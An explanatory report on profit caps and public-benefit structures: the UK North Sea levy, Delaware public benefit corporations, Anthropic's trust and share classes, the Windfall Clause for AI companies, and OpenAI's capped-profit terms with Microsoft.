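British output has been declining since the early 2000s, long before the levy, and independent forecasts of further decline don't isolate the levy's effect. The OBR expects output to fall by about 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2031, or about 14 percent a year if no new fields open. Over five years, those rates would reduce output by 41 percent and 53 percent, so most of the decline would happen even if companies developed every field in the forecast. This comparison doesn't include any reduction the levy might cause in spending on fields that are already producing.

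Project delays and other government decisions make the levy's effect harder to measure. Court challenges held up two large fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, for several years, and ministers approved Jackdaw only in October 2026, according to *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* (Lyon, 2026). *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the government announced a bill in early November to ban new exploration licenses. A company that stops investing in the North Sea may be reacting to the delays or the planned ban rather than the levy.

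Some evidence supports the view that tax changes do more harm than high taxes. Companies told the Australian Treasury review in 2017 that they looked favorably on Norway, which taxes petroleum profits at about 78 percent but rarely changes its rules. They said that Britain's tax increases had reduced exploration and development. These claims come from the industry, and Norway's fields differ from Britain's. But they are consistent with the example above, in which an investment is worthwhile at a constant rate of 78 percent but not if the rate jumps to 78 percent.

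### Whether an agreed threshold lasts

Australia's method is more favorable to investors, but it raised little from gas when exports were growing fastest. Britain's levy can collect money as soon as prices rise, partly because companies cannot use earlier losses to reduce it. The two countries' fields and costs differ too much for total revenue to show which method raises more.

Setting the terms in advance has only partly protected Australian companies. The tax rate has stayed at 40 percent since 1988, but governments changed the uplift in 1991 and 2019 and limited deductions in 2023. The last two changes affected projects already built. A threshold that lets profitable companies pay none of this tax for decades is hard to defend to voters, even if everyone agreed to it at the start.

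Britain's taxes have been less stable. The government raised one of its permanent North Sea taxes from 20 to 32 percent in 2011, then cut it in stages to 10 percent by 2016 as oil prices fell. It cut another permanent tax from 50 percent to zero. The levy also faces pressure from politicians in oil-producing areas. One member of the Scottish Parliament has asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to scrap it (Kerr 2026, *SNP MSP calls for North Sea windfall tax to be axed*). Under the levy's permanent successor, companies would at least know before they invest what they will owe when prices are high, though a later government could still raise the rate or add another levy.

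## Benefit corporations, which have a mission but no cap

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit with shareholders' interests. Unlike the limits on gas companies, insurers and oil producers, which were all numbers an accountant could check, this duty sets no cap, so shareholders can still receive everything the company earns. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are PBCs. The form allows their directors to give up profit for the mission but does little to make them do so.

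### What Delaware law requires

Delaware, where many large American companies register, has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The Delaware Code also requires its share certificates to note conspicuously that it is a PBC.

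The law does not set a weight for each interest. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, but the directors think it could harm the public. They could sell it anyway, cancel it, or spend $20 million making it safer, and could defend any of these choices as a reasonable balance. A court will normally accept the decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

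PBC law does not limit dividends, share buybacks or the price at which shareholders can sell. A PBC also has no asset lock, so if it closes, its shareholders can divide whatever remains after it has paid its debts, as in an ordinary company.

A PBC must send its shareholders a statement about its progress on the public benefit at least every two years. The directors choose the standards for measuring that progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its rules require it. As a result, the public can't easily tell how many companies comply. British community interest companies, by contrast, file their reports with a regulator.

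Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* sets the minimum stake at 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, listing would therefore lower the minimum stake from $30 billion to $2 million.

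But the people who can sue also gain most directly from higher profits. A customer or neighbor whom the company harms can't use this rule. Victorian gas customers had more power here, because any two of them could ask a court to have their gas company's books examined.

### How xAI dropped its status

A PBC can become an ordinary company if its shareholders approve. Delaware used to require two thirds of the votes, but since 2020 a simple majority has usually been enough. Given this freedom to leave, the law professors Fisch and Solomon ask what the form is worth and whether its benefits can last in a publicly traded company.

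Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave up a similar legal status in Nevada after about 13 months, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. xAI registered as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation in April with the purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment, and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. It still described itself as a benefit corporation in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI that November, and did so again in May 2025, before the change became public.

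xAI's investors already had a claim on all of its profits, so giving up benefit corporation status didn't enlarge their share. It only freed the directors from the duty to consider other interests, whereas a New York landlord who left the Mitchell-Lama program could collect far higher rents. The episode shows that a company can drop the status without outsiders noticing for a year, but not whether xAI behaved differently afterward.

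Some ordinary companies have instead become PBCs. The software developer Veeva Systems went public in 2013 and converted in 2021.

### Whether the form puts off investors

Most research on PBCs concerns whether investors will fund them, which is easier to measure than whether directors give up profit. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), a study of venture capital investment, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon concluded that investors were coming to accept PBCs as able to earn an adequate return, but that PBC status may have been a secondary factor in their decisions. Dorff and colleagues expected investment to stay mostly in small, new companies for some time, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since become very large exceptions.

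In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) used data on all Delaware PBCs and found that these companies raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. This is partly because some investors want a social mission. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms raised funds with social aims, and it fell after states adopted policies against considering social and environmental goals in investing.

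These results don't show that an ordinary company could double its chance of funding by becoming a PBC, because founders who choose the form may have other qualities that investors like, or may be more likely to seek venture capital. But the results do suggest that the form doesn't deter investors, who give up much less by accepting a mission than by accepting a cap. The dividend caps on community interest companies deterred at least one fund manager.

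A PBC can also be a certified B Corporation, a label that a private organization awards to companies that meet social and environmental standards. *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a startup with both, Plum, which raised money from traditional venture firms and from investors that sought out its mission. Neither the label nor the legal form limited what those investors could earn.

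### What directors can refuse

The main argument for the form is that it protects directors who turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the directors' advisers' estimate of the company's value that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to control an important place for public debate. The directors of a PBC could have considered the public's interest too.

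If a company has 100 million shares and its directors choose a bid of $50 a share over one of $60 because they trust the lower bidder more, shareholders lose $1 billion. A PBC's directors could defend that choice in court more easily than an ordinary company's. But Twitter was an ordinary company and accepted Musk's offer, so the example shows what the law would let a PBC's directors do, not whether they would have done it.

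The form makes less difference to everyday product decisions. Directors of an ordinary company can also cancel a profitable product if they believe lawsuits or a damaged reputation would cost shareholders more in the long run. That argument is much harder to make when shareholders are about to sell the company for cash, because they will no longer own it.

*A Strong First Step*, a 2026 defense of PBCs, argues that boards that take their legal duty seriously will consider all the benefits and harms of a decision, including those that don't affect profit. This is plausible, but it assumes that the board already cares about the mission. In most PBCs, shareholders elect the directors and can replace a board that gives up too much profit. Anthropic tried to solve this problem by letting people who don't own its shares choose most of its directors.

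### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has a charter that commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation form. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original plan was for the trust to choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority.

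It now has that majority. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust can elect four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and a vacancy. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization, and the others are the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman.

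Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares that separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
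| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date, so the trust could eventually become the most powerful body in the company.

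Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to want large profits, because the trust receives none, whereas a charity that appoints the board and also owns everything above a cap does. But the trustees have no financial reason to resist profit-seeking either, so much depends on who they are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

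### Who can change the arrangement

Anthropic designed the trust as an experiment that others could end. According to the Future of Life Institute, the original terms let a supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The trust would also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A legal paper that Fortune (2026) discussed in June called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's and cited this power to end the trust as one difference.

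Without such a power, investors would have no remedy if the trustees chose directors who wasted money without helping anyone. But investors could also use it to remove the trust for doing its job and blocking a very profitable decision. A high voting threshold makes this harder, but it may not help much when the blocked decision would enrich nearly every shareholder.

The structure for the listed company gives the founders and employees more influence. By Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the two groups can overrule the trust if they act together. Public shareholders can't do this on their own, so a sudden demand from them for higher profits wouldn't be enough to remove the trust. But the founders also own Class A shares worth billions of dollars, so they have a great deal to gain from a higher share price.

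### What Anthropic sold and what it told investors

Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 per share on November 18, 2026, and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale closed on November 20, when the shares ended the day at $88.91. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

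It has become easy to bring a suit over the balancing duty. At $83 a share, investors together need about 24,100 shares to reach the $2 million minimum. They would still have to persuade a court that the directors had failed to balance the three interests, and the law gives directors wide discretion.

Anthropic told investors on the first page of the prospectus that it must balance their financial interests with its mission and the interests of people it affects. It also warned them, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that holders of Class A shares generally won't be able to affect the outcome of shareholder votes, so investors can't easily complain that they expected control. They can still expect profit, because the structure doesn't limit what their shares may be worth. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, but this doesn't cap returns either, because shareholders can gain by selling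 their shares at a higher price.

The registration statement also gives some idea of how the company would balance its mission against competition. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take other steps to slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry did so. Mowshowitz adds that the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. It may be doing this to reassure investors, in which case it could behave better than its prospectus suggests.

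An AI company that refuses to slow down unilaterally isn't clearly putting profit first. If a less careful competitor would immediately take Anthropic's place, slowing down could cost shareholders a lot and make nobody safer. But a company that cared only about profit would make the same argument, and a judge applying the duty to balance interests would have no way to tell which kind of company was making it.

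### Giving away shares

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This is a real transfer of wealth, but unlike a cap, it gives the fund the same fraction of the company whether Anthropic does badly or extremely well.

Suppose Anthropic's charter instead capped the combined amount all shareholders could receive at $3 trillion and gave anything above that to a charity. The table compares this cap with a 5 percent stake, ignoring any dilution of the fund by new shares.

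| Final value of the company | Fund with 5% of the shares | Charity under a $3 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $0 |
| $3 trillion | $150 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion | $2 trillion |
| $15 trillion | $750 billion | $12 trillion |

The fund receives more than the charity would unless the company is worth more than about $3.16 trillion. It also has something to give away now, while the capped company's charity might wait decades and receive nothing. But if AI makes one company as rich as some people expect, the fund would receive only a small part of what the charity would receive under the cap.

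The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion, for a total of about $112 billion given away, or roughly 7 percent of the company's value.

The pledge doesn't limit what the founders can earn. If the share price doubles, each founder's donation doubles, but so does the $4 billion they keep. The pledge covers only the founders' own shares, so Amazon, Google and public investors keep all of their gains. Giving away shares also doesn't weaken the founders' control, because the single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how few other shares they own.

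### Whether AI companies always choose profit

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that any of these structures makes much difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each has promised that its AI will benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that each puts its financial interests first when they conflict with that promise. The report appeared on November 19, 2026, as Anthropic's shares began trading.

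OpenAI is the strongest example for this argument. It began as a nonprofit, then capped investors' returns, and in 2025 became a PBC with no cap. Each change made the company easier to fund and weakened the limits on private profit. Google is a less useful test because it never adopted a legal structure that could have restrained it. Its conduct may show what happens without such a structure, but it can't show whether one would have helped.

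Lévesque points to Anthropic's need for money. The company had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Zinner adds that it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the long run, almost all on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The $117 billion from the offering covers the first year but only about 13 percent of the total. Unless its revenue grows enormously, Anthropic will have to keep persuading investors to fund it.

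This is good evidence of pressure, but needing money doesn't show that a company chose profit over safety. An AI company willing to cancel dangerous products would still need computers to develop safer ones. To show that Anthropic always puts money first, one would need to find decisions in which profit and safety conflicted and see what its directors chose. Even one decision that gave up profit for the mission would disprove the strongest version of Lévesque's claim.

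The gift of 5 percent of the company, a possible counterexample, left other shareholders with a smaller claim on future profits. It shows some willingness to share profits but not to forgo them, because it changes who receives the money without changing which AI systems the company builds or how fast.

Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic without votes. Google and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom bought nonvoting shares in the private sale, and Anthropic also depends on suppliers for equipment and financing. The suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of that financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that suppliers have used them to influence the company. But the trust's power over the board can't stop a supplier from withholding money if its contract allows it.

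Lévesque expects public offerings to make companies even less willing to put their missions above profit, but also sees some benefits. Listed companies have to disclose more under securities law, and activists can buy shares and press for changes. Activists' votes will have little effect at Anthropic while the founders control 50.1 percent. Disclosure may be more useful, because it could reveal how much the company spends on safety and which products it delays.

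Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. That could happen if Anthropic lost customers to Chinese open models that answer dangerous questions its own models refuse. Anthropic's directors could lawfully keep the safeguards and accept lower profits. They could also weaken the safeguards and argue that the mission requires the company to stay competitive.

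## The Windfall Clause proposed for AI companies

An AI company that signed the Windfall Clause would make a legally binding promise to donate part of its profits if they became so large that only an economically transformative AI could have produced them. The clause would set the sum owed in advance, whereas a public benefit corporation doesn't owe the public any particular sum. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues published the full proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, in January 2020 through Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

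### Why sign before the profits arrive

The promise costs a company little while nobody knows which company, if any, will earn windfall profits. Once a company expects those profits, signing means giving up some of them. By then it may also be rich enough to lobby successfully against a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people will negotiate more calmly before some of them become vastly richer than others.

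A company might sign a Windfall Clause early to attract employees who care about its social effects, or to make governments less likely to seize its assets. The mining company Union Minière acted on a similar fear in 1946. It had made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the atomic bomb, and it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalization. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

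### How much a company would owe

The clause measures a company's yearly profit before tax against gross world product (GWP), because a fixed dollar threshold would become easier to reach as the economy grew. GWP is the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the following schedule as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

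| Profit as a share of GWP | Share of that profit donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The 1 percent rate is about what large American companies already give to charity. It is mainly meant to test the arrangement while the sums are small and to provide evidence that the company considers itself bound. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything.

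Suppose gross world product is $120 trillion. One company earns $200 billion a year, about as much as today's most profitable companies, and another earns $2 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Owed on $200 billion | Owed on $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion, at 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion, at 1% | $0.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion, at 20% | $0 | $160 billion |
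| Total | $0.8 billion | $170.8 billion |
| Share of all profit | 0.4% | 8.5% |

The threshold also rises if AI makes the whole world richer. If GWP doubled to $240 trillion, the company earning $2 trillion would owe only $17.6 billion. Profits might never reach the higher brackets, much as some Australian gas projects could go decades without reaching their tax threshold.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for that unlikely case and expect other policies to deal with milder ones. Lower thresholds would raise money sooner but make signing more expensive.

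### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in its interests, but they may still be able to promise to give away billions. Courts generally defer to directors' decisions, and they extend that deference to donations on the theory that goodwill helps the company. A gift must be reasonable in size. As a guide, Delaware courts have looked to the tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, a company's donations would pass 10 percent once its profit exceeded about 1.9 percent of GWP.

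O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later produced a gain of more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were reasonable pay at the time because such a large gain was unlikely.

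In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year and get an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies a payment by 0.9 for each year before it is due, while the standard method divides by 1.1 and gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion.

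Either figure is small for a leading AI company, but the cost depends heavily on the company's prospects. A 10 percent chance of the same payments, starting in ten years, would cost about $207 billion. The legal argument is therefore strongest for companies that are unlikely to pay. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also cite their balancing duty.

Under Delaware law, shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue, so they probably couldn't wait for the windfall before challenging the donations.

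### Breaking the promise or selling the technology

A company about to earn a windfall could decide that breaking the contract is cheaper than keeping it. If it expects to owe $100 billion but thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing in court and having to pay, breaking the contract would cost it $30 billion on average, ignoring legal fees and damage to its reputation.

John Bridge, then a law student, examined this problem under English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. If the company breaks its promise after the profits arrive, a court can calculate what it owes. If the company breaks its promise earlier, the court has to estimate profits that don't exist yet, and may award nothing if they seem too speculative.

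Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, but a company would push for experts who doubt that AI will produce a windfall. Another option is for the company to promise a special class of shares, since English courts are more likely to order a company to hand over something unique than to enforce a promise of money. Bridge concludes that a well-advised company could still escape the clause.

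The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that hasn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose by accepting less than the technology is worth. This reply holds for a cash sale at full value. In Bridge's counterexample, a large shareholder privately expects one division to earn a windfall and forces the company to exchange that division for shares in a company the clause doesn't bind, with the shares going straight to the seller's owners. To undo the deal, the clause's beneficiary would have to prove both that the division was worth far more than anyone had thought and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

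### Moving profit to affiliates or other countries

Splitting a company would save its owners a lot. Two companies earning $1 trillion each would owe $8.8 billion apiece, which together is about a tenth of what a single company earning $2 trillion would owe.

A Windfall Clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Accounting rules already require a parent to include the earnings of its majority-owned subsidiaries. Moving profit to a subsidiary abroad, a common way to avoid tax, would then not help a company avoid the clause. The clause wouldn't cover a business that the owners had separated completely, because there would be no common parent to sign it.

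### Spending the profit before it reaches the accounts

A company could lower its reported profit, and so its donations, by spending more. But under the illustrative schedule, shareholders would keep at least half of every extra dollar of profit. In the 20 percent bracket, wasting a dollar saves 20 cents in donations and costs shareholders the other 80 cents, so companies have much less reason to pad their costs than under a binding cap.

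A company generally could not legally avoid the clause by paying the money out as dividends first, because it must set aside enough to cover its debts, including what it owes under the clause. The company could instead buy property from its shareholders at inflated prices. In a discussion below Bridge's *New Sequence*, Bridge replies that shareholders are unlikely to own anything valuable enough to make such a purchase look honest.

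Useful spending is harder to police when a company times it to reduce its donations. A company could turn one year of $2 trillion in profit and one of zero into two years of $1 trillion by bringing forward research it would have paid for in the second year, which would cut its donations by 90 percent. *The Windfall Clause* suggests using the company's market value instead of its profit, since managers can't easily lower that without angering shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

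### Who would control the money

A company that chose the recipients could use its donations to buy influence. O'Keefe and colleagues outline three alternatives. A fund run by experts could pay for whatever improves people's lives most per dollar. Another option is a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Or a trust could treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, in which case $170.8 billion would come to about $20 per person.

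The expert fund could probably do more good with the same money, but most people would have no say in how it was spent. To guard against corruption, its managers could live in different countries, each grant could require several of their votes, and an outside group could have the right to sue them. None of these arrangements would give the public control of the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the issue for later work.

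### Whether a pledge could make an AI race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack modeled the clause's effect on safety in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

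A company that wins safely gets 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the losing company gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much companies dislike losing. At e = 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the rival, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will accept losing if

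(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level at which it still wins. This level is its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity (e), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner must donate a share τ of its profit and keeps 1 − τ. Let d measure how much the companies dislike the causes that receive the money. At d = 0, donating is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety becomes

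s = Δ(1 − τd) / ((1 − τ)e), up to a maximum of 1.

A larger pledge leaves less to gain from winning, so the rival has less reason to cut safety. The table uses the same lead and enmity, with d = 0.3.

| Share pledged (τ) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 8.5% | 0.43 | 57% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.58 |
| 69% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.79 |

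The leader gains from the pledge because a smaller share of a safe success is worth more than all of a dangerous one. But the pledge has to be large. The company earning $2 trillion would donate 8.5 percent under the illustrative schedule, which barely reduces the risk here. The schedule's top rate is 50 percent, so no company could reach 69 percent.

In the model, any pledge makes an unsafe race safer if d is below 1, which requires companies to see some value in the donations. If they care only about their own profit, losing and donating are both worth nothing to them, so e and d both equal 1. The pledge then cancels out of the formula, and safety stays at Δ however much they promise.

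Companies that don't yet know who will lead may still want to sign. Bova and colleagues find that two companies with an enmity of 0.5 would both gain from pledging the entire windfall if d is no more than about 0.4. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so companies would accept causes they like less.

However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout could prevent it. Companies must also trust the winner to pay, which is what Bridge doubts. In the model, only one company wins, a disaster hurts all companies equally, and they all dislike to the same degree the causes that would receive the money. Real rivals might disagree sharply about where the money should go, especially if they are in different countries. As with the model's other results, the benefit depends on there being no safe way to earn a windfall.

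### Why companies haven't signed

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, but it had already chosen its own caps on investors' returns. Bridge was studying how companies might adopt the clause in seven jurisdictions, including England, India and Singapore, but shelved the project in 2023.

Competition for investors may be one reason, because a company that signs alone offers them a smaller share of the profits from an extreme success than its rivals do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest donating shares instead of cash and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. The prior claim would protect new investors but leave less for the public. The promise has also become more expensive for leading AI companies as their chances of enormous profits have improved.

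### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that governments could take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. Like Britain's charge on drug makers' sales, such a tax would be hard to avoid but could fall on companies that were losing money.

Most of the recent proposals would instead give the public shares. OpenAI has offered to donate 1 to 5 percent of its stock to start a national "Public Wealth Fund" and discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 percent too.

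President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out." Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of half of each major AI company. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the resulting fund at $7 trillion.

The table compares the public's yearly share of profit under these plans and the Windfall Clause, ignoring taxes.

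| | Company earning $200 billion | Company earning $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $0.8 billion | $170.8 billion |
| 5% of the shares | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 50% of the shares | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

A 5 percent stake brings in more than the Windfall Clause until profit reaches about $1.5 trillion, but the public receives cash from the stake only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares.

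Owning half of a company would give the government both power over it and a strong interest in its profits. Kimball warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that the government would then try to make sure the companies never fail. It might also hesitate to restrict a dangerous but profitable product. Wilkins and Tucker reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Nonvoting shares would limit the government's control but not its interest in profits.

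*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Donating a 5 percent stake could be a cheap way to get that insurance. Taking half of their shares by law would be harder because, according to *The Windfall Clause*, American courts might require the government to pay for them.

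An American fund would also mainly benefit Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted worldwide distribution because AI could eliminate jobs in countries that have no leading AI company to tax or own.

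## OpenAI's capped-profit company: the terms and how high the caps were

OpenAI capped its investors' returns in March 2019, ten months before the full Windfall Clause proposal appeared. The best-known cap, 100 times the sum invested, applied only to a few early backers. Microsoft, which supplied almost all of the money, accepted caps that averaged about seven times its investment and were due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not come close to paying Microsoft that much when it dropped the caps in October 2025, and there is little sign that the caps changed what the company did.

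### The terms of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon needed more money for computing than donors would give. It created a partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap and the nonprofit owned any excess. OpenAI negotiated each partner's cap in advance. It said the first-round cap was high because of the risks, and it expected to offer later investors lower caps as it made progress. OpenAI included employees so that it could offer them something like a startup's shares, but it did not announce a cap multiple for them.

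The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

Partners had no right to a payout. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, repeats OpenAI's warning to investors that the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it could put all its cash back into research. The board could therefore delay payouts indefinitely, whereas an American utility commission has to set prices that should produce the permitted return.

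The nonprofit also received a capped stake in exchange for assets it transferred to the partnership. This stake was separate from its claim to everything above the caps.

### Microsoft's caps

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft's cap stayed secret for years. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing that gives it, along with the caps on two later investments. Elon Musk's lawyers wrote the filing for a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. They said OpenAI had left Microsoft's cap out of its announcement at Microsoft's request.

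| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap as a multiple | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | About 7 | $92 billion |

The multiples fell over time, as OpenAI had said they would. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. A multiple of 6 is not excessive for such a risky company. If Microsoft had received the maximum allowed under the cap ten years after investing, it would have earned about 20 percent a year, or 35 percent on its first $1 billion.

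The cap of 100 times the investment applied to very little of the money in OpenAI's for-profit arm. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 percent of the arm's capital, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

### Whether $92 billion was a limit or a forecast

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the $92 billion figure to Microsoft's board in a January 2023 memo. The figure came up in court in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The jury ruled against Musk a week later (Fortune, 2026).

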